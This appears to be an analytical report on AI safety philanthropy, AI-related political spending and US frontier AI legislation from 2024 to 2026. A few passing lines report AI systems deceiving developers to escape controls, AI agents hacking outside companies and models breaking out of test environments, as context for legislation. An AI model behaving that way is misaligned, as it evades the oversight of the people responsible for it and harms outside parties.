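The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, and Open Philanthropy gave $46 million. The largest single gift came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper. The institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, could spend only what it got from selling the tokens, and a large sale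 can push down their price.

These fortunes are hard to add up. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, put its funding at about $2.9 billion in October 2026. Her total includes projected spending and transfers between organisations, which can count the same dollar twice. For example, about half the money in the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grant-maker, came from Open Philanthropy, so adding the two funds' grants together overstates what safety groups received.

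Whatever the right total, the tax rules on foundations and charities kept grants like Redwood's out of the elections.

### Who paid for the campaigns?

Three households supplied $75 million to Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. As Mancur Olson's theory predicts, many other AI companies and investors can benefit from this spending without contributing.

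Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). It ended the campaign far short of that, with more than $20 million unspent. One reason is that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted, according to Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026). AI companies depend on a few thousand researchers who are hard to replace and often disagree with their bosses about regulation, whereas Olson treated a firm as a single actor with a single interest.

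Meta has its own super PACs, which concentrate on state elections. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on them. Gage's totals come from federal filings, so they leave out state races.

Spending on lobbying is steadier than spending on elections. The four big technology companies spent $50.9 million on lobbying in 2025, though not all of it on AI. That was almost twice what Leading the Future's network spent on federal races. No safety donor has matched that level of spending year after year.

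The industry's total also depends on whether it includes donations from Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI. *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Musk gave at least $276 million to help Republicans between July and mid-October. He has a commercial stake in AI policy, but he has many other reasons to want a Republican Congress. Counting his money would raise the industry's side from $27.9 million to over $300 million.

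On the other side, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic had given $20 million of that and gave another $20 million in July. As a 501(c)(4) group, Public First Action doesn't have to name its other donors.

| Donors | Recipient | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
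| Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Leading the Future | $75 million | Industry |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | Pro-regulation industry |
| Unnamed donors, to 30 June | Public First Action | Over $60 million | Unknown |
| Dario Amodei and five Anthropic staff | Public First's super PAC | Over $2.2 million | Pro-regulation industry |
| AI company staff, teachers' unions and others | Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC and a 501(c)(4) | $11.7 million | Mixed |

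The unnamed donors could be philanthropists with no stake in AI, Anthropic staff giving privately, or both, so it is impossible to say how far philanthropy has matched the industry's money. Anthropic's own money is easier to separate, because a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the company had at that point given nothing beyond its first $20 million.

The figure for Anthropic's staff comes from a Bloomberg report relayed in InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026) notes that news outlets disagreed about whether the total was $2.2 million or $1.26 million. The gap is about the size of Amodei's $1 million gift, so some reporters may have left it out.

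Staff at other AI companies also gave to the safety side. Curi names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher at OpenAI, among the donors. OpenAI's president was funding the opposing campaign. Chris Larsen supports another pro-safety committee, You Can Push Back. He co-founded Ripple, one of the crypto companies that had funded Fairshake.

Some of these donors gave in response to Leading the Future's fundraising. One is Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with donations. He told Curi that he began giving because he didn't want AI companies to repeat what the crypto industry had done in 2024. He worried that politicians would keep quiet for fear of a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity". The reverse happened when the coal industry used Al Gore's announcement of his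 climate campaign to raise money.

### What did Anthropic pay for?

In February 2026, Bloomberg Government reported Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action as a pledge to candidates who favour AI safety. Anthropic did not say until July that the group had to keep Anthropic's gifts out of elections. The group's affiliated committees do support candidates, including Republican Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Brian Poindexter, a Democrat who ran for the House in Ohio, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026).

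Anthropic's condition probably made little difference to how much Public First Action could spend on elections. After the second gift, the group had raised over $100 million, less than 40% of it from Anthropic. The condition would therefore limit the group only if it wanted to spend more than about 60% of its money on elections. But lawyers often put the tax limit on a 501(c)(4)'s election work at less than half of its spending, so the group would reach that limit first. The condition does let Anthropic say truthfully that none of its money backs a candidate.

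Amodei's personal gift went to a super PAC and had no such limit. Anthropic's founders do not all support the same causes. Shultz reports that Tom Brown, another co-founder and one of the company's main links to the White House, has begun donating to Republican causes.

Anthropic could gain directly from some of the policies it supports. In its July announcement, it asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips and for action against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic justifies both measures on national security grounds. The measures would also make it harder for Chinese developers to compete with Anthropic and to copy its models cheaply.

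In the same announcement, Anthropic called for mandatory testing, independent evaluation, civil penalties and a way for governments to block dangerous releases. Any of these could delay an Anthropic product, so they are better evidence that the company is willing to accept rules that hurt its business. But OpenAI and Google would face the same rules, which would hurt Anthropic less than rules that applied to it alone. Anthropic has the clearest claim to be acting against its own interest when it supports the power to block releases, because a government could block its next model.

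### How much of the money depends on Anthropic's share price?

Safety donors have invested in AI companies from the beginning. Peter Thiel was the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to study extinction risks from AI, when its founder introduced him to the founders of DeepMind. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor, as Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part.

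Good Ventures now holds part of its wealth in Anthropic shares. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). At the listing price, even 0.1% of Anthropic was worth $1.5 billion, or nine months of Coefficient's giving at its current rate.

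Berger expects far more. He told Smith that if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public, their wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He took the figure from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), she estimated that the two companies would create $370 billion in charitable assets and assumed that donors would spend 10% of those assets each year.

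Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Ransohoff assumed they owned 13% of a company worth $900 billion, which makes the pledge worth about $90 billion. She put the staff's charitable accounts at $60 billion. The remaining $220 billion is about what the OpenAI Foundation's stake of nearly 26% would be worth at a valuation of $850 billion.

Her estimate is already out of date because Anthropic's value has risen. The second column below updates it to the listing price, assuming that the staff's accounts grew in line with the company and leaving the rest unchanged. The update leaves out the new shares Anthropic sold, which slightly reduce everyone else's percentage.

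| | Ransohoff's estimate | At Anthropic's listing price |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $90 billion | $156 billion |
| Anthropic's staff | $60 billion | $100 billion |
| Remainder, roughly the OpenAI Foundation's stake | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Total | $370 billion | $476 billion |
| Giving at 10% a year | $37 billion | $48 billion |

The difference between the two columns does not come from anyone becoming more generous. The OpenAI part is also uncertain, since OpenAI was still moving towards a listing in late September. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Axios reporter Olson (2026) valued the foundation's stake at only $130 billion in October.

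Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing price, to a public benefit fund. The company says the fund will not use the shares to pay for lobbying or political giving anywhere.

These sums cover every cause, and nobody has committed a share to AI safety. If new donors gave $40 billion a year and put 12% into AI safety, as Open Philanthropy did early on, safety groups would get $4.8 billion a year, well over Weiss-Blatt's total for the movement. Little of it could go to campaigns, though. Even the staff's money is largely in donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity.

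The founders' remaining 20% has no such restriction and was worth about $39 billion at the listing price, more than 500 times what both sides' AI super PACs spent on the 2026 federal elections. Anthropic's staff could also sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026).

### Does scrutiny now depend on AI valuations?

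Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that funding for independent scrutiny of frontier AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations.

This applies more to the money Berger expects than to the money safety groups have received so far. The organisation that funded Redwood's work got most of its money from a fortune made from Facebook, and Coefficient could keep giving even if Anthropic's shares collapsed. But Facebook's parent, Meta, also develops AI, so the older money isn't entirely separate from the industry either.

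AI safety groups have already lost funding because a donor's company failed. The FTX Future Fund, whose money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund closed, and many recipients had to return their grants.

Tying safety groups' budgets to the AI industry's success could also make sense. If AI companies prosper, their models are probably becoming more powerful and more widely used, so the groups would have the most money when there was most to check. If the companies failed because AI had disappointed, the groups would need less. The worst outcome would be for share prices to fall while dangerous models stayed in use, for example because cheap competitors had copied them.

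The more serious problem is that an effective law could reduce the money available for safety. If a rule cut Anthropic's value by 10%, the founders' charitable pledge would shrink by about $16 billion. A grant-maker expecting some of that money has a reason to prefer rules that investors would accept, even if nobody at Anthropic asks it to. Donors can remove most of this conflict by selling their shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere, which the listing has made much easier.

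### Does giving against one's own shares show independence?

A donor who owns shares in Anthropic and funds a campaign to restrict AI companies seems to be acting against their own financial interest. On this reading, the shares make the donor more credible, much as a smoker who votes for a cigarette tax is more convincing than a nonsmoker who does.

A donor's shares in an AI company are evidence of independence only if the donor funds policies that could lower the share price. Letting governments block model releases could cost a shareholder a lot, while tighter controls on chip exports to China could make the same shareholder richer.

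If Amodei holds an average founder's share, his stake was worth about $28 billion at the listing price, and his $1 million gift to the super PAC was like a person with $100,000 giving less than $4. The gift shows which side he prefers, but it is little evidence that he would accept a large loss to support that side.

The founders' pledge is a stronger signal, because someone who will give away 80% of a fortune has less personal reason to protect it. But a founder who sincerely wants to do good still has a conflict of interest, because they may believe that each extra billion will save thousands of lives and want to keep the share price high for that reason.

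Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and lacks the companies' personal stakes in their rivalry. Coefficient's support for Redwood doesn't prove this, since the company Redwood investigated was Anthropic's main competitor. The evidence would be much stronger if a group that relied on Anthropic wealth published findings that hurt Anthropic and then had its grant renewed.

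## Has donor-funded advocacy changed AI legislation?

By early December 2026, California and New York had laws on frontier AI, and Congress had passed none. Groups that depend on safety donors worked on both state laws and helped stop Congress from overriding them. In both states, though, the final law was much milder than the bill they first supported.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its official sponsors (outside groups that help write and promote a bill) included the youth-led group Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research charity that had received more than $9 million from Open Philanthropy. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack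 that caused mass casualties, and be able to shut a model down.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. A year earlier, the company had publicly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

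Anthropic, the one major developer sympathetic to regulation, first asked for changes to the bill. Wiener weakened the bill by making many of them, including dropping plans for a new state regulator and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it.

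How much each side spent is unclear, because California's lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on but not what it spent on each. The safety groups persuaded large majorities in both chambers to pass SB 1047, but the companies needed to persuade only Governor Newsom. He vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that a model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

### Was SB 53 a win?

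After the veto, Newsom asked a panel of experts for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had campaigned against SB 1047. The panel's June 2025 report focused mainly on transparency, and Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around it. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
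| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

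The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $20 million to $1 million for a model whose training run used $200 million of computing. The audits were the last provision to be dropped. Legislators removed them from SB 53 shortly before the final votes.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Meta called the law a positive step. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they joined similar federal or European schemes. After he signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed the prospect of aligning state and federal rules. Andreessen Horowitz remained critical.

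SB 53 was a small win for advocates, and the industry largely set its terms. The bill had moved much further than the companies had. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, so SB 53 mostly required the largest developers to do what they had already said they would do. The law does add fines for companies that ignore their own frameworks and legal protection for employees who report dangers. The industry would also have preferred no state law, since much of it was lobbying Congress that summer to stop states from passing any.

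Bills in New York and Michigan had similar rules on publishing safety documents, the Carnegie Endowment found.

### Who stopped the federal moratorium?

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, led the effort to keep the ban in the Senate's version. Senate rules keep provisions that have little to do with money out of budget bills, so the committee rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband grants, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

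Defenders of state laws had a harder fight than most because a budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so they couldn't rely on the 60-vote threshold. They needed at least four Republicans to join the 47 Democrats. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The outcome was less certain than the margin suggests, because by then Cruz had given up and endorsed the removal.

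Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was the senator who mattered most. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reconstructs the last two days of negotiations. On Sunday she agreed to a compromise with Cruz that shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of a performer's likeness. That night LawAI, a legal institute that Open Philanthropy has funded, published an analysis showing that the exemptions might not work. They covered a state law only if it put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, which would have given companies an argument against almost any law. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, and by that night Blackburn had abandoned the deal.

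The safety groups had many allies, and most of them had more influence with a Republican senator.

- Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the moratorium in May. In late June, 17 Republican governors did the same, which made it much easier for Republican senators to oppose something that Trump's advisers wanted.
- Child-safety groups had worked with Blackburn for years. According to Politico, she accepted the compromise partly because she thought it would help her own bill on children's safety online.
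- Musicians and record companies feared losing Tennessee's 2024 law against imitating a singer's voice with AI. Nashville's music industry is among Blackburn's most important constituents.
- Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, reportedly called her office to change her mind. Davis says he also urged Trump not to endorse the compromise.

When Blackburn withdrew, she said the provision could let big technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She didn't mention catastrophic risks.

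Transformer gave a lot of credit for building the coalition to Encode, LawAI and another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), but considered the vote more a victory for opponents of big technology companies than for AI safety. Its editor, Shakeel Hashim, guessed that a moratorium covering only laws like SB 1047 would have passed. He used to run communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, so he had little reason to play down the safety groups' role.

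People outside the movement gave the groups even less credit. The Associated Press reported that the vote followed weeks of criticism from governors and other state officials from both parties. Adam Thierer, a free-market analyst who had pushed for a moratorium, blamed a populist movement that he called "hell-bent on destroying a digital technology sector".

The safety groups' most distinctive contribution was probably the legal analysis, which was cheap and came within hours from donor-funded lawyers who already knew the subject. Democrats and child-safety groups were reading the text too, so somebody else might have noticed the same flaw. But the Senate was days from finishing the bill, and a warning a week later would have been too late.

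Blackburn's later record supports Hashim's guess. In March 2026 she released a draft national framework that would have limited state regulation of AI development but let states keep some powers to protect consumers (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*).

### New York and the president's order

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The bill would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors urged Governor Kathy Hochul to reject or weaken it.

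Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of the bill with the text of SB 53. The sponsors negotiated to restore some of its provisions before she signed it in December, on condition that the legislature amend it. From 1 January 2027, developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office will oversee developers. The final version dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul wanted to sign a bill without angering the industry, and California's law gave her a convenient limit on how far it should go.

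Supporters of preemption had meanwhile tried again. In November 2025 House Republican leaders looked for a way to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Many state officials and conservative populists objected again, along with the safety groups, and the leaders dropped the idea in early December.

On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order instead. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so these laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down. Trump also asked for a preemption proposal for Congress that would spare state child-safety laws, the issue on which the moratorium had failed. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

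The state laws then became stricter. In 2026 Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which requires audits of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. California had dropped a similar requirement less than a year earlier. Illinois would have had much less reason to pass the bill if the moratorium had survived.

### The federal bills of 2026

Washington's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, and donors don't seem to have been the main cause. Bullock, who works at LawAI, dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In June Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models. David Sacks, a technology investor who had advised Trump on AI, tried to stop the order but lost to officials including the Treasury secretary.

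That week Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released their draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the draft would have given the government's AI testing centre $100 million a year and required regular audits by licensed private firms. The auditors would have judged both whether a company's precautions were good enough and whether it was following them.

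In return, the draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought this could override three state laws on frontier developers. The draft was weaker than those laws in some respects. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the California and New York laws, it didn't count a model deceiving its developer to escape controls as a reportable incident.

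The trade divided safety advocates. ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed the draft. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst, argued for accepting it because it would start building a federal regulator immediately, while waiting for a friendlier Congress would delay that work. The advocates' positions may have made little difference, because House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a win before the midterms, and Republican leaders were sceptical too.

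Obernolte and Trahan then spent seven weeks revising the bill and narrowing its preemption. They introduced the result, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. It would have let the commerce secretary stop a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, backed it, as did Fathom, a nonprofit that had promoted licensed private auditors in California the year before. The path from Fathom's idea to the federal bill is some of the clearest evidence that advocates have influenced what legislators write, even when the bills haven't passed.

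In the Senate, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating that chamber's own version, the draft that would have let the government block unsafe models but overridden state laws. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders demanding binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, and opposing any weak federal law that would replace strong state ones. Safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute signed alongside Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, a coalition much like the one that had fought the moratorium.

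Two weeks later the talks had stopped. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the two parties had no agreement and that he was frustrated. In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

On 29 September, the White House announced an executive order and an industry accord, and Vice-President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A new Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, followed in October.

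### Has Congress acted since the elections?

Congress had enacted none of the frontier AI bills by 4 December, a month after Democrats won both houses. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals then before Congress.

| | Who is behind it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Require independent evaluations, but set no binding federal safety standards |
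| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Two House Democrats and one Republican | Put government evaluators inside companies, set safety standards and make developers liable for unintended harm to others |

All three bills would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. Six months earlier, the most ambitious bill in Congress had offered weaker powers in exchange for preempting state laws for three years, and the groups that rejected that trade could now support better bills.

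The better terms have reduced Republican support. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors. Obernolte has not joined the new one, although Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. She said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Rep. Jacobs's office, that the bill leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

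These bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In a letter to the candidates for majority leader, Sen. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, put the likely Democratic majority in the next Senate at up to 56 seats, at least four short of the 60 that most bills need (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He asked the candidates to prepare a plan for their first day and to consider banning AI systems from improving themselves without human control. Trump could also veto whatever passes. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the veto threat to push Democrats towards lighter rules.

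The executive branch has moved faster than Congress. In early December the Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This is close to what safety groups had wanted from Congress, but a president can drop the requirement as easily as he introduced it.

### Better at blocking than at passing?

In Washington, the safety groups seem able to block legislation but not to pass it. Preemption failed in the budget bill and the defence bill and stalled twice in 2026, while no federal safety law passed. This is what one would expect given the advantage of existing policy, which the groups were usually defending.

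Allies explain the safety groups' record better. The groups won when governors, parents' groups and populists wanted the same result for their own reasons, and every preemption bill threatened the interests of some of those allies. The groups lost on SB 1047, where catastrophic risk was the main argument and few powerful groups shared their concern. Illinois and the new federal bills suggest that they can also make progress on passing laws, but the federal bills came after AI agents hacked outside companies, which probably alarmed members of Congress more than any campaign did. Jacobs justified the SAFE AI Act by pointing to models that "break out of test environments".

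Blocking also has a downside, because the 2026 bills that would have overridden state laws would also have created federal oversight. The Great American AI Act would probably have failed whatever the safety groups did, so their opposition may have done little harm. Their next decision on whether to oppose such a bill could matter more. Most of the SAFE AI Act's requirements would take 18 months to start, so even if the new Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

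## What did AI money achieve in the 2026 elections?

AI money probably decided few of the races it entered in 2026. In the most closely watched contests of 3 November, nearly every Democrat with support from an AI super PAC won and nearly every Republican lost, whichever side of the AI debate funded the super PAC. The two sides' most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. They spent about $27 million on it, and the winner was a candidate neither had paid to elect.

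### Why do the spending totals differ?

Transformer counted $72.3 million in super PAC spending by 6 November, with $27.9 million from industry-aligned groups and $44.4 million from groups that want stronger rules. The latter include both Public First's network and populist committees such as Guardrails Alliance. Molly White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, found that AI super PACs had already spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by 3 November.

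The two trackers probably don't cover the same committees. White includes Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group that spent about $2 million on Senate races in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas. Gage calls it an ally of Leading the Future but takes its spending from White instead of Transformer, which suggests Transformer leaves it out. Estimates for single races also vary. For South Carolina's Senate race, Transformer gives $3.2 million, White $4.1 million and press reports $4.8 million. These differences explain at most about $3 million of the $6.7 million gap between the two totals.

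White also reports that $50.2 million of the AI money helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans, which makes the industry's critics look more partisan than they were. She seems to count adverts against a Democrat in a primary as help for his Democratic rivals, so all the spending on the Manhattan race counts as help for Democrats. Without that race, the Democratic total is about $23 million, less than the Republican total.

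Adding up every committee's payments would greatly overstate the total spent, because it would count transfers between committees more than once. Koltai found that $40 million of the roughly $52 million Leading the Future had paid out by early November went to its two sister super PACs, which then bought the adverts. Public First's super PACs also passed money to one another.

Neither White's total nor Transformer's includes state races, where both camps were also spending, as Jenkins (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. One Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas alone, according to The Texas Tribune. Both totals also predate the post-election reports that super PACs had to file by 3 December. Those reports are more likely to reveal late donors than to change the totals much, because super PACs must report large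 advertising purchases within a day or two.

### The fight over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran for the seat that Representative Jerrold Nadler was giving up. In November 2025, Leading the Future made him its first target. It promised to "aggressively oppose" candidates like him across the country, according to an article on Encode AI's website.

Bores was then one of many candidates, and Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that he "wasn't even close to frontrunner status" and that the attack helped him. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). By March Bores had 20%, one point ahead of another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, in a poll reported in Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in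 AI's high-stakes midterm race*. Leading the Future had by then spent $1.95 million on adverts attacking Bores.

Public First Action, which was supporting Bores, supplied that poll, so his lead may have been smaller than reported, or he may not have been ahead at all. But he had clearly become a serious candidate, and the pro-safety group had spent only about $600,000 on him. The publicity from the attack probably helped him more than the group's adverts had.

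Much more money arrived before the vote on 23 June, and published totals for it range from $21 million to $27 million.

- Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million from the Leading the Future and Public First networks together.
- Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him.
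- Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported $8 million against him and $19 million for him from all the pro-safety super PACs.

Everyone agrees that roughly $8 million was spent against Bores. Subtracting that from Sledge's total leaves about $13 million from Public First's network. That is $2 million less than Stan's figure, perhaps because Stan included money that Public First gave to allies. The rest of Rogelberg's $19 million came from committees outside the network. One was probably Dream NYC, whose donors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

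Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores finished a few thousand votes behind. Pro-safety donors had outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, but Lasher also had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg. Including that money, Bores's supporters spent $19 million and the other side about $18 million. Rogelberg adds that Lasher was the favourite anyway, so the result is weak evidence about whether safety money can persuade voters.

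Leading the Future got little from Bores's defeat. The winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he said he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of the industry. Leading the Future didn't publicly celebrate, even though it had devoted more than a quarter of its election spending to the race.

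The safety side also got a poor return if its aim was to change votes in Congress, because it spent more than two-fifths of its total for the year on one primary in which both leading candidates supported the same state law. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation. Public First could still tell other legislators that if the industry attacked them, somebody would spend twice as much to defend them.

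### Easy primaries, hard general elections

Most of the candidates the two networks backed in other primaries won, though many would have won anyway. By late June, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, and Bores was the only Public First candidate who had lost, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* cites two Texas Republicans, for whom Leading the Future's Republican arm spent $747,550 and $511,025. Both won more than half the vote in the first round, so neither race was close.

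Crypto's super PACs inflated their record in the same way. Fairshake's network boasted of winning 86 of 93 races in 2026, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was a favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Gage counts three competitive races that it entered, and its candidates lost all three. The largest was in South Carolina, where Democrat Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham, whom she had nicknamed "Data Center Darline". Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina also lost. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) counts only South Carolina as competitive, possibly because Leading the Future's network spent its $509,000 on Buckhout during her primary.

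Public First deliberately supported both parties. The Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener, who had written California's frontier AI bills, and Manny Rutinel, who unseated a Republican in Colorado. Four of the five Republicans it backed lost. The table covers the general-election candidates Gage names for each network and leaves out industry-backed candidates in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
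|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |

Party alone predicts 12 of these 13 results. The exception is Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who beat an independent with the help of $13.5 million from Fairshake. In a Florida House race, the Democrat backed by the industry network beat the Republican backed by Public First.

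Wiener's win is harder to attribute to the national mood, since his San Francisco seat would have stayed Democratic in any year. In October, Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting him. But he was already a prominent state senator, and one victory can't show how much the money helped.

The Republican defeats hurt the safety side, which still needs Republican votes in the Senate. Public First had been trying to cultivate Republicans who would support AI rules.

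Other industry money did no better. Alliance for a Better Future's Senate candidates lost in all four states above. Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate despite more than $64 million in crypto money against him (White 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

### How impressive is eleven out of eleven?

Two populist committees had the best record of the election. Guardrails Alliance opposed five candidates in the general election, and Tomorrow Together, which a former Kamala Harris campaign official helps to lead, opposed six. All of them lost. Both committees opposed Jon Husted, the Republican senator whom Brown beat, so they had ten targets between them, although Gage and others reported eleven wins out of eleven. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

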